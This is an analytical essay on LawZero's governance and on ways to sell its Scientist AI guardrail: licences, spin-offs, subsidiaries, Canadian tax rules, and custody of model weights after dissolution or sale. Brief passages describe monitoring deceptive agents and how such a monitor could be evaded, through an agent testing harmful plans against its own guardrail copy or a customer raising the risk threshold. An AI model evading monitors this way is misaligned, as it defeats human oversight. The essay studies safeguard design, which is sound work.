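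The July paper makes Bengio somewhat easier to replace, because other researchers can now study the conditions he thinks a safe Predictor must meet. Much of the work remains unfinished, though. LawZero could appoint a deputy scientific director now and let that person lead a complete training experiment, including deciding whether to stop it if the results are poor. It could also add to its board a second AI researcher who does not work for Bengio.

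Fundraising may be easier to hand over to someone else. LawZero has advertised for a director of development to expand its international fundraising, according to ZipRecruiter. Donors who know several of LawZero's leaders are less likely to stop giving when one of them leaves.

The choice of the next scientific director could change LawZero more than a vote on its purposes would. The new director might prefer commercial agents to the Predictor, or conclude that fine-tuning open models is good enough, and Bengio might no longer be there to object.

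## Licences, spin-offs and subsidiaries

LawZero has not decided what it will sell or to whom. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told Patriquin that it saw "multiple pathways". It plans to start with a guardrail that attaches to existing models. It might also build its method into the products of companies such as Cohere, and "maybe at the end" it would have its own model to compete with ChatGPT and Claude.

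LawZero's job adverts show that this work is at an early stage. It wants to hire a *Technical Product Manager (Applied Research)* to find uses for early versions of Scientist AI, ask industry partners what they need, and later help to "acquire customers". Another advert mentions both guardrails and general-purpose models (LawZero). LawZero also wants to hire a lawyer to help establish its intellectual property strategy, so it may not yet have decided what to patent, publish or keep secret.

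LawZero has announced no pilot, licence or paying customer, and Be Giant names none for the demonstrations planned for 2027. When LawZero launched, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) reported that it would reject profit motives and expand through partnerships with governments or other research institutions. Selling a guardrail is compatible with this approach, but paying customers will want a say in how the guardrail works.

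### Who would buy a guardrail

Patriquin cites a forecast by the market research firm Precedence Research that annual sales of AI trust, risk and security products will grow nearly 500%, to US$21 billion by 2035. One per cent of that would be US$210 million a year, about as much as Canada and Germany have promised LawZero in total. Such forecasts are often wrong, but businesses have a plausible reason to buy these products. Major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI, so a business that uses agents may have to bear those losses itself.

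LawZero will have competitors. In June 2026, HiddenLayer, a Texas security company, announced that it would protect North, Cohere's platform for business agents (HiddenLayer, 2026). Its software looks for malicious tool use and for prompt injection, which is hidden instructions in text that an agent reads. The announcement gives no figures for how well this works. But Cohere already has a supplier for some of its agent security, so LawZero would have to offer something better or different.

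Some competing products are free. In October 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify text according to a policy the user writes. LawZero hopes its guardrail will give probabilities that people can trust even when the monitored agent is trying to deceive them. It still has to show that the guardrail does this better than the free models.

A guardrail also needs a lot of information about its customers. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), Iulian Serban, its head of research and development, describes a system that analyses the "actions, responses and history" of other AIs. A bank might refuse to send such records to LawZero's servers and ask to run the guardrail on its own servers, which would require a copy of the weights.

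### Four ways to reach users

LawZero could publish the model, license it to companies, let a separate company develop it, or own a company that sells it.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who earns the money | What LawZero can forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone who builds a product on them | Very little, except the use of its name |
| Licence | LawZero, plus any customer that runs its own copy | The customer, which pays LawZero a fee | Whatever the contract lists |
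| Spin-off | The new company | Its shareholders, who may include LawZero | Whatever it reserved when it transferred the technology |
| Subsidiary | The subsidiary | LawZero, as the owner | Anything, while it keeps the votes |

### Open publication

LawZero already publishes research papers, and publishing the weights would fit its aim of treating AI as a global public good. Researchers anywhere could test its safety claims, and a hospital or a small country could use the guardrail without asking permission. LawZero would earn nothing directly from the weights, so donors and governments would have to keep paying for the work.

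The main danger of publishing the weights is misuse, because anyone who has them could run the model without the software that blocks dangerous questions. An agent could also test harmful plans against its own copy of the guardrail.

LawZero could reduce these risks by publishing its code, tests and small models while keeping the largest weights private. Another option is delayed open-source publication, in which a developer restricts a product at first and makes it open source after a fixed period. The programmer Simon Willison has discussed this approach on his weblog. A two-year delay would give LawZero time to earn some income and find faults, but any help a model could give with making a biological weapon would still be dangerous when the delay ended.

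If LawZero fine-tunes someone else's model, that developer's licence may also limit what it can publish. Some developers release permissive and restricted models in the same family (IntuitionLabs, *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses*, 2026), so LawZero would have to check the exact version. The American company Liquid AI, for example, lets nonprofits use its models free, but businesses with annual revenue of US$10 million or more need a paid licence, even for modified versions. A large hospital company could therefore have to pay to use a guardrail that LawZero built from one of these models and gave away. The limit also counts the revenue of companies under common control (Liquid AI), so LawZero could not avoid it by creating a small subsidiary if the group's total revenue was too high.

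### A licence and its limits

Under a licence, LawZero would keep ownership of the model and permit certain uses. It could run the model on its own servers and let customers send it questions, or give each customer a copy. Four restrictions matter most for safety.

| Restriction | Possible term | How a customer with a copy could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Field of use | Only for monitoring AI agents | Send the Predictor questions about chemistry or hacking |
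| Resale | No sharing of weights or selling of access | Let a contractor or sister company use its servers |
| Modification | No retraining and no change to the risk threshold | Edit the model or the software around it |
| Military use | No use by or for armed forces | Describe a military project as cyber security |

The ban on modification has to cover the settings as well as the weights. With the threshold α at 0.69, the guardrail blocks answers that would double a small risk. A customer annoyed by too many refusals could raise α to 2.3, and the guardrail would then allow any answer that multiplied the risk by less than ten. The model would be as honest as before but give much less protection.

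Whether a customer obeys the licence depends partly on the chance of being caught. Suppose a company would earn C$10 million by breaking the licence but have to pay C$50 million if LawZero found out. A company that cared only about money would break it if the chance of detection were below 20%. LawZero could detect many breaches if the model ran on its own servers, because it would see the questions, but it would depend on audits and whistleblowers if the model ran on a customer's servers.

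A licence is hard to enforce once a model's weights have spread, as Meta found with Llama. In February 2023, Meta offered the first Llama models to approved researchers only, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta later published newer Llama models under a licence that banned military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used a Llama model to build a military intelligence tool. Meta said that this was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to take the model back. Days later, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, which shows that a licence's restrictions also depend on the owner wanting to keep them.

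Licences can also include a government's aims. Willison quotes the licence of GLM-130B, a Chinese language model from 2022, which prohibits any act that "may undermine China's national security and national unity". If Canada or Germany asked LawZero for a similar clause, the result would be hard to call a global public good.

The law offers only partial help. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it does not bind someone who downloads a leaked copy. Copyright could in principle apply to that person, but courts have not settled whether it protects weights, which a computer produces rather than a human. Patents could cover parts of the training method, although many countries refuse to patent pure mathematics. Canada and the United States let inventors apply within a year of publishing an invention, while European law generally requires them to apply before publishing. If LawZero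 did not file before releasing its July 2026 paper, it has probably lost the chance to patent the paper's ideas in Germany.

LawZero could enforce its rights to its name more easily. Mozilla gives away the code for its Firefox web browser but restricts who may call a modified version "Firefox". LawZero could similarly reserve the name "Scientist AI" for versions that passed its tests. The restriction would matter to a company that wanted to reassure customers or insurers, but it would not stop a criminal.

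### Spin-offs

A spin-off is a separate company that licenses or buys a laboratory's technology and raises money from investors. It can hire salespeople, offer shares to staff and take commercial risks that a nonprofit should avoid. LawZero might receive shares and royalties in return. But it would not control the company unless it kept enough votes, and its influence would shrink as investors bought in. If LawZero began with 20% and the company issued new shares equal to a fifth of the enlarged total in each of three funding rounds, LawZero's stake would fall to

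20% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 10%.

Bengio co-founded Element AI, a Montreal company that helped businesses use AI. The American software company ServiceNow bought it in 2020 for US$230 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Investors had put in more than that, about US$257 million. ServiceNow mainly wanted the staff and technology, and wound down most of the work for existing customers.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has produced several start-ups through an incubator, which helps researchers and entrepreneurs form companies and became independent of Ai2 in 2022. One of Ai2's best-known spin-offs was Xnor.ai, co-founded by Ali Farhadi, who later became Ai2's chief executive. Xnor.ai made image-recognition software small enough to run on cheap devices. Apple bought the company in January 2020 for a reported US$200 million.

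Wyze, which makes home security cameras, used software from the spin-off Xnor.ai to recognise people. Xnor.ai cancelled the contract shortly before news of Apple's purchase came out, and Wyze had to remove the feature. Wyze admitted that it had been a mistake to let Xnor.ai cancel at any time without giving a reason. If an AI company bought a LawZero spin-off and cancelled its contracts with rival AI companies, those rivals could lose their guardrail.

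A spin-off is also an unreliable source of research money. A nonprofit that owned 10% of Xnor.ai would have received US$20 million when the company was sold, less than two months of Ai2's 2024 spending. A spin-off can also give a laboratory's funders a financial interest in what the laboratory studies, as happened when Kyutai's donors invested in Gradium.

LawZero could use the original licence to protect itself and its users. The licence could be non-exclusive, require the company to keep serving customers for two years after a sale, and allow LawZero to revoke it if a military contractor or a leading AI developer bought the company. Investors would pay less for shares in a company under these terms, and LawZero might have to accept the lower price.

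### A subsidiary the nonprofit owns

LawZero could keep much more control by owning the company, as the OpenAI nonprofit did at first. It could then appoint the directors, refuse to sell shares and forbid particular customers. A nonprofit that owns its company can still depend on one outside company, as Mozilla does.

The Mozilla Foundation, a California charity, created the Mozilla Corporation in 2005 and owns all of it. The corporation develops Firefox and earns most of its money from Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine and also makes Chrome, Firefox's largest competitor. The corporation's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that Google paid about 85% of that, or roughly 77% of the total.

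Muhlheim was testifying in an American competition case that Google had already lost. The government wanted the court to ban payments like these because they helped Google keep its monopoly in search. Mozilla's stated mission is to keep the internet open to all, yet it opposed the ban, and Muhlheim warned that losing the income could put Firefox out of business. The judge banned exclusive deals that September but let Google keep paying. Mozilla may have been right that a ban would weaken an independent browser, but it could not judge the question impartially because its own survival was at stake.

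Mozilla sometimes acted against Google's interests despite depending on it. Since 2019, Firefox has blocked many advertising trackers by default, although Google earns most of its money from advertising. Mozilla has also changed partners. In 2014, it agreed to make Yahoo the default search engine in the United States for a reported US$375 million a year. The contract let Mozilla leave and still be paid if it disliked a new owner of Yahoo. Mozilla used this clause to leave in 2017 after Verizon bought Yahoo, and later received US$338 million in a legal settlement, about 90% of one year's payment.

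Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation has a much stronger position. Through a holding company, it owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has 77% of the votes, because its special shares carry ten times as many votes as ordinary ones. Its own rules forbid it to sell those shares. Novo Nordisk can raise money on the stock market without giving investors control, and the dividends pay for grants of around US$1.4 billion a year. The foundation also paid for most of Gefion, a Danish supercomputer for AI research.

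The foundation used its votes in October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to the American company Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs. It wanted to replace more of the board than the directors would accept. The chair and six other directors agreed to leave, and in November the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became the company's chair. This shows that a nonprofit owner can defeat a company's board even when other investors own most of the shares. But the foundation acted to improve the business, and it is harder to find a foundation that has given up a large part of its income for safety.

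#### How foundation-owned companies perform

Novo Nordisk is one of many Danish companies that belong to foundations, so economists have compared such companies with other firms. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen did no worse than other listed companies. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer.

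This is good evidence that a company doesn't need profit-seeking owners to be well run, but weaker evidence that a foundation would make a new company succeed, because founders usually give a foundation a business that already makes money. A mature manufacturer also doesn't have to double its spending every year to keep up.

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen measured how separate each foundation was from its company, for example by counting the people who sat on both boards. Companies did better when the foundation was more distant. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a distant board acts more like an outside owner and judges managers by results. The finding is a correlation, but it is a reason for LawZero not to put its own directors in charge of a subsidiary. OpenAI has put its own directors in charge of one, and since November 2025 Novo Nordisk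 and its foundation have had the same chair.

### Canadian limits on business income

Canadian tax law could rule out some of these routes, depending on LawZero's status. The Government of Canada describes it only as a nonprofit corporation formed in May 2025, so it could fall into any of three tax categories.

| Tax status | May it run a business? | May it own a company? |
|---|---|---|
| Registered charity that carries out its own work | Yes, if the business is linked to its charitable purpose and remains secondary to it, or if volunteers do nearly all the work | Usually |
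| Nonprofit research corporation | No | It must not acquire control of one |
| Other nonprofit organisation | Only if any profit is incidental to its nonprofit purpose | Yes, but relying on dividends could endanger its tax exemption |

The second category exempts corporations that exist only for scientific research and spend at least 90% of their income on it in Canada. It suits a laboratory funded by grants, but if LawZero had this status, it would have to change its status before selling a guardrail. The Berlin office might also make the 90% requirement harder to meet.

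A charity could argue that licensing a guardrail is a natural offshoot of its safety research. It would struggle more to argue that the business was secondary if most of its staff worked on it. The penalty for running an unrelated business is 5% of the business's gross revenue the first time and 100% for another breach within five years. On licence income of C$60 million, the penalties would be C$3 million and then C$60 million.

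The rule for other nonprofits is vaguer. The Canada Revenue Agency holds that an organisation that aims to make a profit can lose its tax exemption, even if it spends the profit on good work. Courts have sometimes been more lenient. In the *Gull Bay* case of 1984, a judge let a First Nation's logging corporation keep its exemption because it used its profits for community welfare.

A taxable subsidiary avoids some of these problems, and it can pass on more of its profit if its parent is a charity. Suppose LawZero's subsidiary made a profit of C$40 million and paid tax at Quebec's combined rate of 26.5%. A company may deduct charitable gifts worth up to 75% of its profit. If LawZero were a charity, the subsidiary could give it C$30 million, pay C$2.65 million in tax on the rest and pass on the remaining C$7.35 million as a dividend, for a total of C$37.35 million. If LawZero were another kind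 of nonprofit, the subsidiary would pay C$10.6 million in tax and could pass on only C$29.4 million.

### When licences pay for 80% of the budget

The laboratory in the earlier example spent C$75 million a year, of which a government paid C$60 million. Suppose the public money has ended and licence fees have replaced it exactly, so customers now pay for 80% of the budget and donors pay for the rest. One large AI company pays C$40 million a year, and ten smaller customers pay C$2 million each. The laboratory has C$15 million in reserve.

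| Event | Income lost per year | How long the reserve lasts without cuts |
|---|---|---|
| One small customer leaves | C$2 million | 7½ years |
| The large customer leaves | C$40 million | 4½ months |
| The laboratory withdraws the guardrail from everyone | C$60 million | 3 months |

The directors still make every decision, but the laboratory can't afford some of the options. If tests showed that the guardrail missed a dangerous kind of attack, and repairing it would take six months, withdrawing the guardrail would bankrupt the laboratory, so the directors would be tempted to leave it in use with a warning. The large customer also wouldn't need to threaten anyone if it asked for a higher α, fewer refusals or a delay in publishing bad results about its agent.

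Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that created risky mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave many of those securities their highest grade. LawZero's planned independent evaluations team would help, but the same customers would in effect pay the evaluators' salaries.

LawZero would have less of this problem if it sold to the businesses that use agents instead of to the companies that develop them. A hospital or a bank suffers when an agent does harm, so it has more reason to want an honest guardrail. Be Giant describes the aim as giving control to "those using and deploying" AI. Thirty customers paying C$2 million each would provide the same C$60 million, and none could do much damage by leaving. But LawZero would need many more staff to find and support thirty customers than to find and support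 one.

The laboratory could also save part of its fees. If it limited its spending to C$45 million for three years, its reserve would grow by C$90 million to C$105 million. It could then lose every customer and still operate for three and a half years on its savings and donations. In Canada, however, a nonprofit that isn't a charity may endanger its tax exemption by building up surpluses it doesn't need for its work, so LawZero would have to document why it needed a reserve this large.

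### What if nobody uses the guardrail?

A licence so strict that it drove every customer away would be useless. Suppose agents attempt 100 harmful actions a year. A guardrail that covers 10% of agents and catches 95% of their attempts would stop 9 or 10, while one that covers 60% and catches 80% would stop 48. On these figures, LawZero should accept a somewhat weaker product, or less control over it, in exchange for far more users.

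The comparison changes if customers respond to the guardrail by taking more risks. Patriquin cites the research organisation RAND, which reported that spending on trust and security could pay for itself by encouraging people to use AI. That is a good argument for selling a guardrail, but it also means a guardrail could increase the number of dangerous attempts. In the second case, the guardrail misses a fifth of dangerous attempts. If its customers gave their agents five times as many chances to do harm, 60 harmful actions would get through among customers and 40 elsewhere, the same total as with no guardrail.

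Averages also matter less for the catastrophes that worry Bengio most, because a single uncovered agent could cause one. Covering the two or three most capable systems might therefore reduce the risk more than covering thousands of ordinary ones. The companies that own the most capable systems have their own safety teams and little need for LawZero's product. These companies may adopt it only if a law, an insurer or a large public customer requires it.

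LawZero's work can be used without LawZero selling it. LawZero could publish a test for guardrails, and Canada and Germany could require the agents their ministries buy to have a guardrail that passes it. Companies could then use LawZero's guardrail or build a better one. LawZero would earn less this way, but it could report a dangerous fault without losing most of its income.

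## What happens to the models if the nonprofit closes, sells or converts

A licence protects users only while someone can enforce it. If LawZero closed, ran out of money, merged or became a for-profit company, someone else would decide what happened to its weights, code and training data. If LawZero is a federal corporation, most of the rules for these changes are in the *Canada Not-for-profit Corporations Act* (2009).

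| Ending | Who decides | Who else has a say | Who gets the money | Who gets the weights, code and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolution | Members, by a two-thirds vote | A court, if an interested person asks it to supervise | Creditors, then usually a charity or public body | A buyer, or whoever receives them as a gift |
| Insolvency | A trustee or receiver | Creditors and the court | Lenders with security, then other creditors | Normally the highest bidder |
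| Merger with another nonprofit | Members of both, by a two-thirds vote | Both boards; creditors can object | Nobody | The merged nonprofit |
| Sale to a company | Members, by a two-thirds vote | Competition and national-security officials | The nonprofit | The buyer |
| Conversion | Members, by a two-thirds vote | Sometimes a court | The nonprofit, in cash or shares | The new company |

### Dissolution

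A nonprofit that closes voluntarily must pay its debts first. It must also return any property that a donor gave on condition of getting it back at dissolution. A chip maker that set this condition could recover its donated processors. But a government that paid for a training run would need a separate contract to claim the model, because it gave money rather than the weights themselves.

If the nonprofit is a registered charity, its remaining assets must go to "qualified donees", a tax-law category that includes other registered charities and Canadian governments. The same rule covers a "soliciting corporation", one that has recently received more than C$10,000 in a year from public donations or Canadian government grants. Carters (2013), a law firm, describes this threshold as low, and LawZero's fundraising is far above it. The German government has promised about half the public money,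 but it isn't a qualified donee, so it couldn't receive LawZero's remaining assets under this rule.

Other nonprofits distribute their remaining property according to their articles. If the articles don't cover this, the federal Act divides the property equally among the members, so people who could never take a dividend could still profit from closing the organisation. Any property not disposed of by the date of dissolution passes to the federal Crown.

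A charity that loses its registration can also lose its assets. According to Corporations Canada, it then owes a tax equal to 100% of the remaining value of its assets, though it can reduce the tax by giving assets to eligible charities within a year.

### Why a rule about value doesn't protect a model

These rules determine who benefits from the assets, but they don't restrict who may use them. Under the Government of Canada's Act, a court-appointed liquidator can sell any property by public auction or private sale, and borrow money against it. The liquidator could sell the model weights to an arms manufacturer and give the proceeds to a children's hospital without breaking the Act.

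Suppose a laboratory closes with C$10 million in cash and equipment and C$8 million in debts. A defence company offers C$40 million for the weights, and a university with a good safety group offers C$5 million. After debts, selling to the defence company would leave C$42 million for charity, compared with C$7 million if the laboratory sold to the university. The laboratory could choose the university, or even give it the weights, because its existing assets cover its debts.

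If the debts were C$20 million, the university's offer would leave creditors C$5 million short. The defence company's offer would pay them in full and leave C$30 million for charity. A liquidator who must pay creditors would have little choice but to accept the defence company's offer, even if everyone involved thought the university was the safer owner.

The law also treats the weights as a thing that one owner hands to another. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The charity that received the model could not tell whether a supplier, customer or former employee had kept a copy.

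### Insolvency

When a nonprofit cannot pay its debts and a trustee or receiver takes over, the Act's dissolution rules are suspended and the trustee works for the creditors. A lender with a claim on the weights is paid before the other creditors, and charity gets only what is left after all creditors are paid. Canadian insolvency law generally lets a customer keep using licensed technology as long as the customer meets its obligations, so an exclusive licence could remain in force after the laboratory that granted it has closed.

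The case of the genetic-testing company 23andMe shows that sensitive data can be sold in bankruptcy. The company filed for bankruptcy in the United States in March 2025 with genetic data on about 15 million customers. Several states objected to a sale without customers' consent. The drug company Regeneron bid US$256 million, but a nonprofit controlled by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, won with a bid of US$305 million. The nonprofit promised to keep the existing privacy policy, but it had also made the highest offer.

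Restrictions on grants may give less protection than donors expect. When Laurentian University in Ontario sought protection from its creditors in 2021, it had mixed research grants and restricted gifts with its operating money and spent some of the restricted money on other things. A funder that wants to keep its money out of a bankruptcy should insist on a separate account, and preferably a formal trust.

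### Mergers, sales and promises

A nonprofit can also merge with another one. Burke-Robertson and Man (2010) explain in *Countdown to the Canada Not-for-profit Corporations Act Practice Tip #7* that a merger needs the approval of both boards and at least two-thirds of the votes cast by each nonprofit's members. Members who normally cannot vote may vote on the merger. The nonprofits must notify creditors owed more than C$1,000, who have 30 days to object, but donors have no such right.

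The merged nonprofit automatically takes over all the property and contracts. The merger agreement sets its directors and purposes, so a broader aim such as "advancing AI research" could replace a narrow ban on agents.

In a sale, the nonprofit would give the buyer the weights in exchange for money. The federal government can block a foreign buyer on national-security grounds, but that power would not apply to a Canadian buyer with worse safety practices. The nonprofit may therefore have to rely on the buyer's promises.

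Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders got Google to promise to create an ethics board and not to use their technology for military purposes. Google never publicly named the board's members. The founders later sought legal independence through a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that many charities use. They argued that one corporation should not control very powerful AI.

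Google ended those talks in 2021, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, and the founders could not recover the independence they had given up in the sale. By then, DeepMind depended on Google's money and had little to bargain with. Its parent company had waived £1.1 billion of its debts in 2019. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab in 2023, and in 2025 dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. DeepMind's scientists did gain a lot from the sale, including the computing power behind AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and whose results are free to use.

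In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy the model-hosting site Hugging Face for US$12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would remain open to the whole industry and would not require anyone to use Nvidia's processors (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNBC that he wanted to keep running an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia (DW).

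A year before this deal, Delangue turned down a US$500 million investment from Nvidia and called concentrated power the biggest risk in AI, according to HotHardware's *It's Official*. His change of mind may be reasonable, but users who relied on his earlier position had no vote on it. They also have no published contract that would let them enforce Huang's promise.

Even if Nvidia keeps the promise, it will gain useful information. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) notes that Nvidia could see which models are becoming popular and which datasets customers download. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first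 half of 2027, so its commitment as an owner is still untested. Officials could try to make the promise binding, but they are concerned about competition rather than what a dangerous model might do.

### Conversion and the problem of price

A federal nonprofit cannot directly re-register as an ordinary federal company. Canada's federal nonprofit law lists the other federal laws it can re-register under, which include those for banks and cooperatives but not the general law for business companies. The nonprofit may move its registration to a province or another country if two-thirds of the members' votes favour the move and the federal registry is satisfied that it will not harm creditors or members. This test does not cover harm to donors or the mission.

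The more likely route is to transfer the work to a new company for cash or shares. The nonprofit then has to decide what an unfinished technology is worth, often on the advice of managers who will work for the buyer.

American health insurers faced this problem in the 1990s. Health Net, a California nonprofit, became a for-profit company in 1992. A new charity, the California Wellness Foundation, received 80% of the shares and about US$300 million, partly in promised future payments. Executives bought the other 20% for about US$1.5 million. Four years later, their shares were reportedly worth about US$315 million.

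The shares were cheap partly because the company's large debt to the foundation made them risky. Even so, an increase of that size suggests that the executives got a very good price. The foundation shared in the growth because it also owned shares. If it had accepted only the US$300 million, the buyers would have kept all of the increase.

In 1993, Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. It argued that it had not converted and therefore owed charity nothing. Consumer groups and legislators objected, and state regulators eventually required a payment. In 1996, two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received more than US$3 billion between them.

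The foundations gained billions of dollars for health care, but nonprofit control of the insurer ended. The company's managers and investors controlled the business, and most of the HealthCare Foundation's WellPoint shares went into a trust that generally had to vote as the company's board recommended.

#### When the value rises tenfold

Suppose a nonprofit sells a model for C$200 million, and three years later the model is worth either C$2 billion or C$20 million. The table shows what four kinds of payment would be worth to the nonprofit by then, in millions of Canadian dollars.

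| Payment | Model worth C$2 billion | Model worth C$20 million |
|---|---|---|
| C$200 million in cash | 200 | 200 |
| C$100 million in cash and half the shares | 1,100 | 110 |
| All the shares | 2,000 | 20 |
| C$150 million in cash and 30% of any later value above C$200 million | 690 | 150 |

With cash alone, the nonprofit gets a tenth of the model's eventual value if the model succeeds. The last arrangement gives it much of the safety of cash and some of the growth, but the later payment depends on the model's profits, and the buyer could try to reduce it by moving those profits to another part of its business.

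The original price can be fair even if the model's value later rises tenfold. If the model had a 10% chance of being worth C$2 billion and would otherwise be worthless, the C$200 million price equalled its expected value. But if managers privately knew that the chance was 30%, its expected value was C$600 million, and the nonprofit lost C$400 million by trusting the lower estimate. Managers who expected shares in the new company would have a reason to withhold the higher estimate.

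Ordinary valuation methods work badly for assets like LawZero's technology. Nvidia agreed to pay about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of roughly US$150 million, and Estrada (2026) attributes that multiple to Hugging Face's strategic position in open-source AI. An appraiser who used ten times revenue would have valued the company at US$1.5 billion. The same method would value LawZero's technology at nothing, because LawZero has no revenue.

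The highest bidder may also be the worst owner. An AI company might outbid any hospital for a guardrail model, either to keep it from competitors or to stop embarrassing tests of its own agents. An independent valuation and competing bids would help the nonprofit get a fair price, but they wouldn't stop the buyer from shelving the model.

### Losing control without a sale

A company can get most of what makes a laboratory valuable without buying it. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two co-founders of the start-up Inflection AI, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about US$650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models. Inflection kept ownership of its technology, but it stopped competing to build the best chatbot and turned to business customers. Inflection was a public benefit corporation with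 a legal duty to consider the public, but this did not prevent the team from leaving.

Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with about 30 of the company's 130 employees. Google reportedly paid US$2.7 billion, partly for a non-exclusive licence and to buy out investors. Character.AI kept its chatbot service but began to rely more on other developers' models. In 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its engineers. The US Justice Department has since examined that deal, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*.

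Regulators can treat such a deal as a merger. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority did so with the Inflection deal, then cleared it because the authority did not expect harm to competition. Its test did not cover whether the public would lose an independent safety laboratory.

LawZero's directors could probably approve a licence like Inflection's without asking the members, and its employees can resign without anyone's permission. Offering each of LawZero's 40 or so staff shares worth US$2 million would cost a company about US$80 million, about a third of what LawZero's backers have given or promised. If they all left, LawZero would still have the weights and the licence fee, but nobody who knew how to continue the training.

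### Arranging custody in advance

LawZero has published no succession plan for its models. Its September 2026 funding announcement and its website as of December don't name a successor or describe an escrow arrangement, a duty to delete the models, a public right to take them over, or a ban on pledging their weights as collateral. Its articles of incorporation may say who would receive its remaining property, and its funding agreements may cover the other points, but it has not announced any such terms.

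Naming a successor in the articles would be the easiest step. The successor would have to be a qualified donee when LawZero closed, so the articles should also name a substitute. The federal government or a university with charitable status could qualify. The successor would need secure computers, staff who understood the model and enough money to run it. On the earlier estimate, ten million guardrail checks a day would cost about US$20 million a year, so even six months of service would require a reserve of about US$10 million.

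An escrow agent, an independent company that holds something until agreed conditions are met, could keep an encrypted copy of the weights. LawZero could split the key among five people or institutions so that any three could unlock it. The copy could still be unlocked if two key-holders were lost, but three dishonest ones could work together to release it. Each extra copy also increases the risk of theft.

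An escrow for Scientist AI would need to hold the training code, data and logs as well as the weights. Bengio's safety argument depends on how the Predictor was trained, including whether training rewarded it for the consequences of its answers. A successor that received only the weights could run the model but could not check that argument.

In *Chandos Construction v. Deloitte* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that a contract cannot take value away from creditors just because a company becomes insolvent. A clause that gave LawZero's weights to a university for nothing when LawZero went bankrupt could therefore be void. An earlier trigger, such as cash falling below six months' expenses, would be safer. But a court could still reverse a gift made when LawZero was already close to insolvency.

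A ban on pledging the weights to lenders would keep one lender from seizing them ahead of other creditors, but LawZero would still own them, so a bankruptcy trustee could sell them to repay its creditors. LawZero might also break the ban if it badly needed a loan, and a lender that didn't know about it might be able to keep its claim to the weights.

A stronger arrangement would put the weights in a separate trust from the beginning. The trust would own each model, borrow no money and license the model to LawZero for research and approved uses. If LawZero failed, its creditors could claim its computers and bank accounts, but not the models, which it had never owned. The trustees could then choose a new operator. They would need to be independent of LawZero's board and suppliers. LawZero would also find it harder to borrow without its most valuable asset.

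A duty to delete makes sense for a model that nobody can hold safely. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission imposed a similar duty on the photo app Everalbum, requiring it to delete face-recognition models built from improperly used photos. But nobody can prove that the last copy is gone, and deleting a good guardrail could leave its users with nothing to check their agents. Creditors of an insolvent laboratory could also bring a claim against its directors for destroying a valuable asset. LawZero would have to agree to the duty before it borrowed, and limit it to models that an independent reviewer judged too dangerous to transfer.

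Canada could instead reserve the right to take over the model in an emergency. Britain does something similar for energy suppliers. When Bulb, which had about 1.5 million customers, failed in 2021, a court appointed special administrators and the government paid to keep it running until another supplier took over. A similar right would help hospitals or ministries that relied on LawZero's guardrail. But a government would also be tempted to declare an emergency when it wanted the Predictor for its own purposes. The contract should therefore require an independent finding that LawZero could no longer operate safely, and forbid military use after a takeover. Germany would probably want a vote as well.

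None of these arrangements would stop researchers from leaving, and the trust would work only for models it owned before LawZero got into trouble. LawZero can set up the trust most easily now, before it has a valuable model. Later, lenders and customers with rights over the weights might have to agree to the change, and some could ask for something in return.
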